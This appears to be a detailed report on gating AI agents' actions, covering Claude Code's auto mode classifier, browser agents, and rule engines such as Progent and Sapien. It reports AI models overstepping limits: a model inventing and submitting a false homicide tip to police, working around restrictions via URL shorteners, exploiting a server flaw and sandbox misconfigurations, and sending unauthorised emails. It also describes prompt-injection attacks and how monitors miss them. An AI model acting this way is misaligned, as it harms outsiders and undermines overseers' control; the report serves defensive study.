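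The testers rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
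| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have mattered most.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but testers failed to reject most of the dangerous commands even early on. Auto mode hands the decision back to the user after repeated blocks. A user who has seen few requests may be less tired, but the study gives little reason to expect them to read the command carefully.

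The study's design probably understates how well people catch harmful commands in their own work. The testers had no code of their own to lose and no customers to worry about, whereas a developer who sees the name of their own production database in a command has a reason to stop. The study also altered only one request per session, after many harmless ones, so it measured how well people notice a rare and sudden threat. That is a fair model of some accidents, but in others the agent drifts gradually towards something harmful, and an attentive user has several chances to notice.

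The commands may also have been easier for the classifier to judge than those it handles in practice. Most of its mistakes in March were about consent, which is in little doubt when a command is clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for either side of this comparison, and a gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also sells the product and commissioned the study.

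These objections weaken the 13.6% figure more than they weaken the ranking. Working on their own code would have to make developers more than six times as vigilant for them to match the classifier. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He is more doubtful about its protection against prompt injection. A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs recorded no successful attacks on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, but he wants more independent confirmation. One attack that worries him is an ordinary-looking instruction to run a malicious tool.

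### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

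This evidence is weaker than the tester study because users chose the mode themselves. In Vorwerck's accounts, an engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, and they could show more harm even if manual review were better at preventing it.

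The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flag 100 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions and 30 of every 10,000 manual ones. Serious harm would occur in 2.4 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions and 1.9 of every 10,000 manual ones, which reverses the ranking. According to Vorwerck, auto mode sessions also run nine times as long without interruption, so comparing the modes per session and per action could give different results.

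### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. From version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan. That version was out by 12 November, when Soldani (2026) checked the descriptions in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* against version 2.1.322.

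Users who have chosen another mode keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off. Unattended runs with no mode set start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has set up a way to approve it. Organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law also start in manual mode.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some customers restrict other actions. Vorwerck describes, for example, an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people because he does not want Claude to speak for him.

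### AmPermBench: deliberately ambiguous requests

An independent test in April had produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Every request has a clear goal, but many leave the exact target unclear. One request names the job to cancel, while another refers only to a stale job that "could use attention". Each test environment also contains items that resemble the right target, such as a similarly named job that belongs to someone else. A fixed rule based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment determines what the agent may touch.

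Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model labelled each safe or unsafe under the rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Safe actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |

Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

Part of the gap between this and Anthropic's 17% comes from file edits. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits inside the project directory, which skip the classifier. All 51 unsafe edits went through. In these environments, files in the project recorded the state of the system, such as which jobs existed. When the agent could not find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting an object, it edited those files instead. Nothing suggests that it was trying to evade the classifier.

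Anthropic exempted edits in the working directory from the classifier because developers can review them before they take effect. That holds for source code, which does nothing until someone builds and deploys it. But an edit to a file that a running system reads takes effect at once, so the edit is itself the commit point. Claude Code cannot determine from a file's location whether a running system reads it. The exemption still applies, except to a list of protected paths.

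The edits do not explain most of the gap. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The remaining explanation is ambiguity. If a user asks the agent to cancel a stale job and it cancels the wrong stale job, the action still appears to match the request. The classifier could detect the error only from a small difference in a name or from facts that appear only in the tool results that Anthropic removes. Most AmPermBench cases are of the kind in which the classifier had already misjudged the user's consent. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their rate directly with the 17%, because they measured a different workload.

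The table shows that auto mode blocked 19.0% of unsafe actions and 19.8% of safe ones, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. This is a more serious result than the 81%, and it also holds for the actions that reached the classifier. Results varied by task. For cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unsafe actions and only 6 of 57 safe ones, which is useful but far from reliable. For restarting services, it blocked 1 of 4 unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones.

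The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode on and 29.7% with no permission checks. The difference is four tasks, which could be chance.

AmPermBench and the tester study cover very different cases. The classifier misses about one in nine commands that are clearly dangerous and unrelated to the task, and most actions of the right kind that are aimed at the wrong target. Both occur in ordinary work, but neither test measures their proportions.

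### Later tests

Anthropic has changed the classifier since April. In a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier. The miss rate across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic never had access to, fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were malicious by design, so the result is weak evidence of how the classifier handles ambiguous requests.

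In September, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, instead presented auto mode with calls that a task did not need, to see which it would allow if an agent proposed them. They weighted each call by the harm it could do, so that an irreversible payment to an outsider counted 27 times as much as an unnecessary read. Auto mode allowed 30% of this weighted total, while four research systems allowed between 8% and 13%. But it was also the least obstructive, refusing at most 2.5% of the calls that a task was entitled to make, compared with 5% to 40% for the others on the same calls. It lowered the share of tasks completed by 3.4 percentage points.

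Sharma and colleagues had to put each test call into the agent's system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's messages, because auto mode allowed every call they put into the user's message. It did so because it is designed to treat the user's words as consent. The classifier, like a confirmation step, is therefore poor protection against the user's own mistakes.

In October, Wu and colleagues tested the blind spot shown in their "make clean" example. They ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product as sold. With auto mode, 14.8% of 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark ended in harm, compared with 19.7% without any approval step. The run without approval used different agent software, which may account for some of the difference. In another 102 tasks, they hid the harm inside a tool that the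 user had asked the agent to run. Of these tasks, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 71.6% without approval.

Making the classifier stricter does not solve this. Wu and colleagues tried a more suspicious classifier that also worked from text, and harm fell to 17.6%. But that classifier also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions of the 102 tasks, which had the same request and command but a tool that did only what it should.

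Their alternative, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to keep its effects. It saves a copy of the agent's container, an isolated environment with its own files, then runs the command in the container with the network disconnected. It records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and what connections it tried to make. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why. This is a form of staging because the command's effects remain reversible until the decision.

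When Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, harm on the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%, and Caper blocked only 2.0% of the safe twins. On SABER, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. Running the command first adds about half a second when Caper allows the command.

The tests did not include an attacker who knew about Caper. A malicious tool could detect that it is in a trial run and delay its harmful actions until later. Caper also works only for effects that stay inside the container. The request that deleted PocketOS's database went to Railway's servers, so restoring a local copy would not have undone the deletion. With the network disconnected, that request would have failed, and the report would have shown an attempted connection to Railway but not which data the request would have deleted.

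## Submitting a web form: browser agents and the false police tip

A browser agent operates websites by clicking and typing, so most of its lasting effects occur on someone else's computers, as the PocketOS deletion did. In July 2026 one of Anthropic's models made up a tip about an unsolved homicide and sent it to the Philadelphia police through an ordinary web form.

### The tip and its discovery

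The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In an automated test, it was inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police department collects tips about open cases, and filled in the form, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" around a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a perpetrator.

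Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The department had not known about it until then, 81 days after the submission. Staff found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to police. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

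Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) followed on 9 October. It covers this case and several others, some on US government websites, and says that all of them had "minimal real-world impact". The tip did have minimal impact, but that depended on its being marked as spam at the receiving end, which Anthropic did not control. Once the model had submitted the form, the tip was in the police department's records and Anthropic could not withdraw it. If a detective had received it, Anthropic could have sent a correction, but only after someone at Anthropic had noticed the mistake.

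### A gap in the instructions

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. Submitting a false tip breaks none of these rules, unless wasting police time counts as destructive.

If Anthropic had enforced the same list with a gate in the browser instead of putting it in the prompt, the tip would still have gone through, because the list covered only the kinds of harm its writers had thought of. A gate that allowed only listed actions, such as reading pages and following links, would have stopped the tip without anyone having to foresee it. But it would also have blocked every harmless form, and a test of how well a model uses websites has to include some of those.

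In another case in Anthropic's report, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. A gate on submissions would have helped, because the problem was the model's conduct, not a missing rule. Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in the report as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make this less likely.

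### Why a click does not reveal a commit point

A gate on a tool named send_payment can use the name to identify calls that will move money. A browser agent's tools are for generic actions such as clicking, typing and pressing Enter. The call that opens a menu has the same form as the call that files a police report, so a gate needs other evidence to distinguish them.

| What the agent does | It may only | It may also |
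| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks "Continue" | Open the next page of a form | Place an order |
| Clicks "Save" | Store a private draft | Publish a change |
| Presses Enter | Start a new line | Send a message |
| Causes a GET request | Load a page | Cancel a subscription |
| Causes a POST request | Run a search | File a report |

The last two rows concern HTTP, the protocol browsers use to communicate with websites. Each request has a method. The HTTP standard classes GET as safe, meaning that the request is meant to read something, not change it. Forms that change something normally use POST. A gate that let every GET through and held every POST would be easy to build and test.

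A gate on POST requests would keep interrupting harmless work, because many sites use POST for searches and other requests that change nothing. It would also miss some harmful actions, because the standard only sets out how sites should behave. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by loading links before the user clicked them. Some web applications, including the project management service Basecamp, had put their delete commands behind ordinary links. The program followed those links and deleted users' data, although it was only meant to read pages.

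An agent can disclose data without a final click. Some pages send text to the server as the user types, to suggest search terms or save a draft. If an agent types a password into such a box, it has disclosed the password before it clicks anything. A GET request can also carry private data in its URL.

The effect of a request depends on code on the website's server, which neither the agent nor the browser can inspect. A gate on the user's side therefore has to infer where the commit point is. Three kinds of design infer this from different evidence.

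### Training the model to ask first

The model has the most evidence because it receives the user's request and the page's contents, and it writes the text that goes into the form. A developer can train it to stop and ask the user before any step with consequences.

OpenAI did this with Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) reports a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories, including purchases and emails. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, an agent that takes five consequential steps has a 34% chance of taking at least one without asking, if the failures are independent. The figure does not measure how often the model asked needlessly, which would cause approval fatigue. It is also nearly two years old and describes a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, so it is a poor guide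 to current agents.

More recent evidence does not include a rate. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that later deleted PocketOS's database. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the report's finding that the model was at times too eager when coding or operating a computer's graphical interface, and took risky actions without asking permission. In rare instances it sent unauthorised emails to complete a task.

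Sending an email is one of the easier commit points to recognise, so these failures may have another cause. A model can recognise that a step is consequential and still take it because the task seems to require it. Training models to identify consequential steps better would not correct that, but a gate outside the model could, because it does not depend on the model's tendency to finish the task.

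The Philadelphia test was automated, so a model that paused to request confirmation would have needed either a person on call or a rule that treats no answer as a refusal. Claude Code follows such a rule in unattended manual mode. If the test software had instead answered every question with "continue", training the model to ask would have made no difference.

### Confirmation and a second model in the browser

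In December 2025 Google described a design that moves some of these decisions into the browser. Its *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) sets out several layers:

- **A second model** reviews each action that the agent proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so that text on a page cannot influence it directly. After a veto the agent has to plan again, and repeated vetoes can return control to the user.
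- **Limits on sites** divide the web for each task into sites the agent may only read, sites where it may also click and type, and everything else.
- **User confirmation** comes before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a password saved in Chrome. The agent should also ask before it completes a purchase, sends a message or does anything else of consequence.

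When Google released the agent to paying subscribers in the United States in January 2026, it still had the agent pause at certain steps, such as purchases and social media posts.

Chrome can trigger some of these confirmations more reliably than others. It has the address of every site it opens, and a sign-in with a saved password has to go through its own password manager, so ordinary code can detect both events regardless of how the agent interprets its actions. But a purchase or a message on an arbitrary website looks like any other click to the browser, and a model has to recognise what the click means. For these steps, Chrome's confirmation has much the same weakness as Operator's.

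The second model resembles the classifier in Claude Code, which also works without the untrusted text. It is well suited to stopping prompt injection but poorly suited to the Philadelphia case. There, the agent had been told to invent a task for the page and carry it out, and filling in the page's main form fits that assignment. A reviewer that checked only whether the action served the goal would have had good reason to approve it. Limiting the agent to certain sites would not have helped either, because the test had selected the police website. The tip was wrong because it was false and real investigators might read it. To catch that, a reviewer needs to consider harm to outsiders as well as the user's wishes.

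Anyone shown the words "I may have information regarding this case" above the name of a police website would have known, without any technical skill, that the statement was false. But a person can judge the actual submission only when the confirmation shows the destination and text as the browser copied them from the form. If the agent writes a summary instead, such as "complete the contact form", the person is judging the agent's account of what it is about to do.

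### Checking HTTP requests

Whether an agent uses the mouse, the keyboard or a script, its actions reach the website only as network traffic. ceLLMate, a research system, places its gate there. Zhou and Zhang note in their survey that it intercepts the browser's HTTP requests, and that controls of this type can cover routes that a check on the agent's declared tools misses.

A request is hard to interpret by itself, for the reasons given above. ceLLMate's answer is an "agent sitemap", a list that translates a site's requests into actions with a recognisable meaning. For a tip form, the process would work like this:

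1. The agent clicks the button, and the page prepares a request containing the tip.
2. ceLLMate, which runs as a browser extension, holds the request before it leaves the browser.
3. It looks up the request in the sitemap and finds that this address, with these fields, means "submit a tip".
4. It checks whether the policy for the current task permits that action, then releases or blocks the request.

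The design's main advantage is that the website's developers can write the sitemap. They know what their server does with each request, so they can specify where the commit point is, which a browser or a second model would have to infer. They can also set rules that every agent must follow on their site. The police department could have declared that no agent may submit a tip, which would have protected it from any agent that used the system, whichever company made it.

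For that to work, the department would have had to write a sitemap and update it as the site changed, and Anthropic would have had to run its test in a browser that enforced it. A test that visits random webpages will mostly reach sites without a sitemap. The gate then has to either block requests it cannot translate by default, which stops many sites from working, or allow them, which lets the tip through. Zhou and Zhang note that, in general, the precision of such systems depends on how well the policy's restrictions map onto the requests they control.

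ceLLMate also has to choose a policy for each task, and it uses a language model to derive one from the user's request. "Book a table for two" gives the model a fairly clear idea of which actions to permit. An instruction to do something typical on whatever page comes up gives it almost none.

Anthropic's October report describes other cases that a gate on form submissions would miss. In one group, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Obtaining data can be unauthorised even if nothing on the website changes, so a gate that held only actions that change the website would let this through. In another group, Claude got around limits in its page-fetching tool by using URL shorteners, which replace a long web address with a short one that redirects to it. A gate that compares addresses with a list has to check the destination after every redirect as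 well as the address the agent supplied. In a third group, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. No sitemap would list that action, because the site's developers did not know that their server allowed it.

A gate inside the browser also lacks complete mediation if the agent has a shell. Zhou and Zhang list coverage as one of the things this family of controls depends on.

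### Removing the connection

Anthropic took the blunter step of switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these" (the report, quoted in Bot Mutiny).

If a test runs without an internet connection, nobody has to judge which clicks matter, because no form the model submits reaches anyone. This covers actions that nobody foresaw, including the false tip, as well as those on a list. It also covers cases that a gate on submissions wouldn't stop, since the model can't reach a paid database, a URL shortener or a vulnerable server. Engineers can also check that a machine has no route to the internet far more easily than they can check that a classifier recognises every consequential form.

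A test that staff believe to be offline may still have a connection. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reported on a review of recent internal evaluations. The review found that staff had made various mistakes in configuring sandboxes, the isolated environments for tests, and that models had made use of these mistakes. None of this compromised an outside system, and the review found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's sandbox to reach outside resources it was not supposed to.

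By then, Anthropic had added a check for this situation. A classifier looks for aggressive probing of a test environment, attempts to escape it, and unexpected internet access. When it flags one of these, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits tests run without internet access, where any sign of a connection is a warning. It is less suited to a test like the one in July, in which the model was supposed to be online and filled in a form on a page it was supposed to visit.

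Disconnecting prevents Anthropic from testing its models on the live web, though researchers can use copies of websites instead. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark for browser agents, provides working replicas of a shop, a discussion forum and other common types of site, where an agent can place orders or post messages without affecting anyone. Replicas work well for measuring whether an agent can complete a task and whether it asks before the final click. But a few replicas cannot reproduce the variety of the web, and Anthropic learned what a model would do with a police tip form by sending it to arbitrary pages. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that a site is a copy.

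Some tasks, such as booking a restaurant or renewing a permit, can't be done offline because the agent has to reach the real site. Within Anthropic, the suspension covers evaluations, but the October report also describes actions during internal use.

A developer can limit an agent's web access without removing it, by letting the agent read only stored copies of pages or connect only to sites whose owners have agreed to take part. Either limit would have kept the tip from reaching the police. But stored copies would rule out testing anything that depends on a site's response, and an agent limited to consenting sites could reach much less of the web.

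If Anthropic restores access once its monitoring works, the timing of that monitoring will matter. A monitor that reviewed each run afterwards could have reduced the 81 days to a few hours, and a prompt warning would have let the police discard the tip before anyone acted on it. To prevent the submission, the monitor has to decide while the browser is still holding the request. Like the other gates, it then has the problem of telling a tip form from a search box.

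## Checking every tool call against written rules: Progent, Sapien and execution grants

Many agents act by calling tools with names such as send_payment and labelled arguments such as an amount and an account number. A gate in a browser has to interpret each click, but ordinary code can check a tool call against a written rule without a classifier to infer what the user wanted. The hard part is writing a rule that fits the task.

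### The hook before the tool runs

Several agent frameworks offer hooks, where a developer can attach code that runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool executes it. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) lists PreToolUse in Claude Code, beforeShellExecution in Cursor and on_tool_start in LangChain. The framework waits for the attached code to allow the call, deny it or ask a person.

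A policy for the invoice agent could be this short:

| Tool | Condition | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| send_payment | The account is not on the approved list | Deny |
| send_payment | The amount is over €5,000 | Ask |
| send_payment | Any other payment | Allow |
| read_file, find_supplier | None | Allow |
| Any other tool | None | Deny |

The rule engine works down the table and applies the first row that fits. Suppose that the agent proposes three payments:

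1. It proposes €1,200 to the supplier's listed account. The first two rows don't fit, so the engine allows the payment.
2. After reading the doctored invoice, it proposes €1,200 to the attacker's account. The first row fits, and the engine denies the payment.
3. It proposes €18,000 to the listed account. The engine holds the call until someone approves or rejects it.

The last row of the table also blocks any tool for editing supplier records, so the agent cannot use one to add the attacker's account to the list before paying. The same row blocks tools that a developer adds later and forgets to write a rule for.

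However, this policy doesn't take earlier calls into account, so if the agent proposes the first payment twice, the engine allows it twice. It would also allow €4,900 for an invoice of €490, because neither the call nor the rules contain the invoice total.

Uchibeke's company, APort, publishes a rule engine of this kind, the Open Agent Passport. It denies a call if the policy is missing or the service is unavailable, and a decision takes a median of 53 milliseconds. In a live test with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. Under a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded. An engine that compares arguments with a rule should block every call the rule forbids, so the result mainly confirms that the hook ran every time. It doesn't show how much legitimate work the restrictive policy would allow.

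### Progent: rules that a model writes and a solver compares

A developer can write the invoice agent's policy by hand because the agent has one job. An assistant that handles email, travel and payments needs different permissions for each request, so writing every policy by hand is impractical. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the policy from the user's request.

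Each Progent rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum, a list of permitted values or a text pattern. The engine checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally tells the agent why, so that the agent can try something else.

The model often cannot write the whole policy at the start. In one example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to post a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack, so the agent now needs permission to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Forwarding the inbox would also need permission, and both requests reach the policy-writing model through text that a tool returned.

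Progent separates updates that remove permissions from those that add them. It uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that every call the new policy allows was already allowed by the old one. Any other update needs approval. The injection may fool the model into proposing an email permission, but the solver will classify the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

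Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task success stayed close to that of the undefended agent.

In these runs, Progent approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore stopped nothing, and the results measure how well GPT-4o wrote rules. GPT-4o wrote the first policy before reading any untrusted text. With that policy frozen, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. This requires a careful reviewer, but only 6% of updates were expansions, so there was less to read than with approval of every call.

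*Progent* also reports that most of the successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those the task needed, and that handwritten rules stopped them all. Progent does not address attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as persuading an agent to favour the attacker's product among several valid choices. It also does not cover the agent's written answers or clicks on a screen.

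*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool result could lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver resolves this objection only if someone is willing to refuse updates that expand what the rules allow. The objection still holds when these updates are approved automatically, as they were in the main tests.

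### Sapien: a policy fixed before the agent reads anything

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps tool results almost entirely away from the model that writes the policy. That model receives only the user's request and the tool documentation. Some of the information the policy depends on is not yet available, so the model writes rules that refer to what the agent will find later.

For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to list the invoices before paying. The vendor must be Acme, and the amount must match the invoice data. An attacker who controls that data can change the values being compared but not the comparison. An enforcer tracks the agent's steps and their results, and denies any call that isn't a permitted next step.

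This closes both gaps in the invoice table. The €4,900 payment is blocked because the invoice says €490, and a second payment is blocked because the policy permits only one. But if someone has changed the account number on the invoice, a rule that compares the payment with the invoice will still find a match. Preventing that requires a trusted list of accounts or a rule about where the number came from.

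Sapien relies on fixed code, with two exceptions. If a user says "do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy leaves a gap, which the model fills after the agent has fetched the list. Anyone who can edit the list can then give the agent permissions, as if the user had typed the tasks. The policy can also use a language model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. An injection may make that model answer wrongly, but the policy's other conditions still apply.

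Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that the attacker controlled the agent and could fool any model that read untrusted text. They looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a list of permitted tools for each task, with no conditions on arguments.

| Test | Attacks ruled out by the tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
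| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the task doesn't, so even a plain list does well there. For Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and software tasks, Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that misuse the tools the task requires. The doctored invoice is this kind of attack, so the Toolathlon figures are the better guide to it.

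Sapien left 5% to 7% of attacks open on AgentDojo and Progent left 1.0%, but the two tests measure different things. In Progent's test, an attack had to deceive GPT-4o before the rules came into play, and 60% failed to do that even without a defence. Sapien's test assumed the attacker controlled the agent from the start.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On a sample of Toolathlon tasks, they finished 43 of 80 runs instead of 45. Tasks took much longer, mainly because writing the policy takes the model a while. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without it.

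### When a generated rule is wrong

Some of Sapien's rules were too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". Another blocked an update to a rent "standing order" because the system stored it as a one-time payment. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of such blocks within one retry, usually by trying a different approach. On AgentDojo, the blocks mostly stopped the action the user had requested, such as changing a payment, and 11 of the 20 task runs with a block failed.

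Other rules were too loose. One specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient, so a hijacked agent could have redirected the money. Another used the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real one unrestricted. Comparing each policy with the tool's list of parameters would catch the second error but not the first, because a rule that omits the recipient is still well formed.

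Users complain when an overly strict rule stops a task, but a rule that is too loose has no visible effect until an attacker uses it. A company that fixes only the rules users complain about will therefore loosen its policies over time.

One remedy is a second set of rules that generated ones cannot override. Progent lets an organisation write permanent rules, and a call they forbid stays forbidden whatever rules the model writes for the task. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) give this role to the data's owner, whose policy sets the most that any agent may do, and a particular agent's policy can only narrow those limits. For the invoice agent, the approved-payee rule belongs in the permanent set, where it would reduce the damage if a generated rule failed to restrict the recipient.

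Better rules would not stop most of the attacks still possible under Sapien, because more than four-fifths of them on each benchmark depended on the meaning of text. In one Toolathlon task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The agent uses the same tool to write to the same file whether it reports the feedback honestly or not.

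### The check at the tool, and 467 write calls

A rule also has to be attached in the right place. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) compared two places for the same rule. The agents served simulated bank customers and had to verify a customer's identity before any write call (one that changes the bank's records).

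One design divided the conversation into phases, such as greeting, verification, planning and execution. Ordinary code decided which phase the agent was in and offered only that phase's tools. If the agent entered the execution phase while the customer was still unverified, the code sent it back. The other design let the agent work freely, but intercepted any write call made before verification succeeded and told the agent to verify first.

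| Design | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added control | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.009 |
| Check between phases | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.016 |
| Check at the tool | 0% | 0.490 | $0.022 |

With the check at the tool, none of the 467 write calls came before verification. The phase design failed because it ran its check when the agent entered the execution phase, not when it made a write call. The code inferred the phase from indirect signs and was sometimes wrong. If the agent made a write call while the code placed it in another phase, the call went through unchecked.

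The phases also withheld tools the agent might have needed and caused repeated retries. The share of write calls with the right arguments fell from 72.2% to 53.3%, and in this benchmark one wrong write usually fails the task.

The zero is expected, since the check runs on every write call. The more useful finding is that the check did not visibly reduce task success. Success rose from 0.462 (43 of 93 tasks) to 0.490 (47 of 96), but this is too small to count as an improvement, because repeating another condition changed its result by about three tasks.

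Lim and colleagues also tested the tool check under easy conditions, in a single run on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which received exactly the documents it needed. Without any control, that model wrote too early in only four tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 41.7% of tasks. Interrupting an agent that often could have a larger effect on its success. The rates also depend on the customer simulator. Qwen3.5-Flash wrote too early in 32.0% of tasks with one simulator and 10.4% with another.

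### Execution grants: approving one exact action

When the invoice agent proposes to pay €18,000, the rule engine sends the request to a person for approval, which may take an hour. In that hour, the agent may revise the payment, or someone may remove the supplier from the approved list. If the system records only that "the payment" was approved, it may make a payment the person never agreed to.

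An execution grant prevents this by tying the approval to one exact action. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify how such grants should work in a set of rules called EBL-Core. For the invoice, the process would be:

1. The agent completes the proposal, including the amount and the account. It can leave nothing to fill in later.
2. A checker compares the proposal with the policies and the required evidence, such as the person's approval and the supplier's entry on the list. It records a cryptographic fingerprint of everything it used.
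3. If the checker allows the payment, the system issues a grant for that action, with an expiry time.
4. When the payment software presents the grant, the system compares the fingerprints and checks the conditions again.
5. The system marks the grant as used and makes the payment in one indivisible step.

If the agent changes a digit of the account number, the fingerprint no longer matches. If the company removes the supplier from the list, the evidence has changed and the proposal needs a new decision. A second attempt to use the grant fails.

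The last step has to be indivisible because otherwise two requests could both pass the check that the grant is unused, and both payments would go through. In each of 100 trials, Wu, Zhang and colleagues sent 32 simultaneous requests to redeem one grant, and exactly one succeeded. But their grant store and the payment's effect were both inside a small test program. A company cannot usually update its own records and a bank's in one indivisible step. If the connection drops after the bank receives the order, the company may not know whether the payment went through. Zhou and Zhang note that a retry can then repeat the operation.

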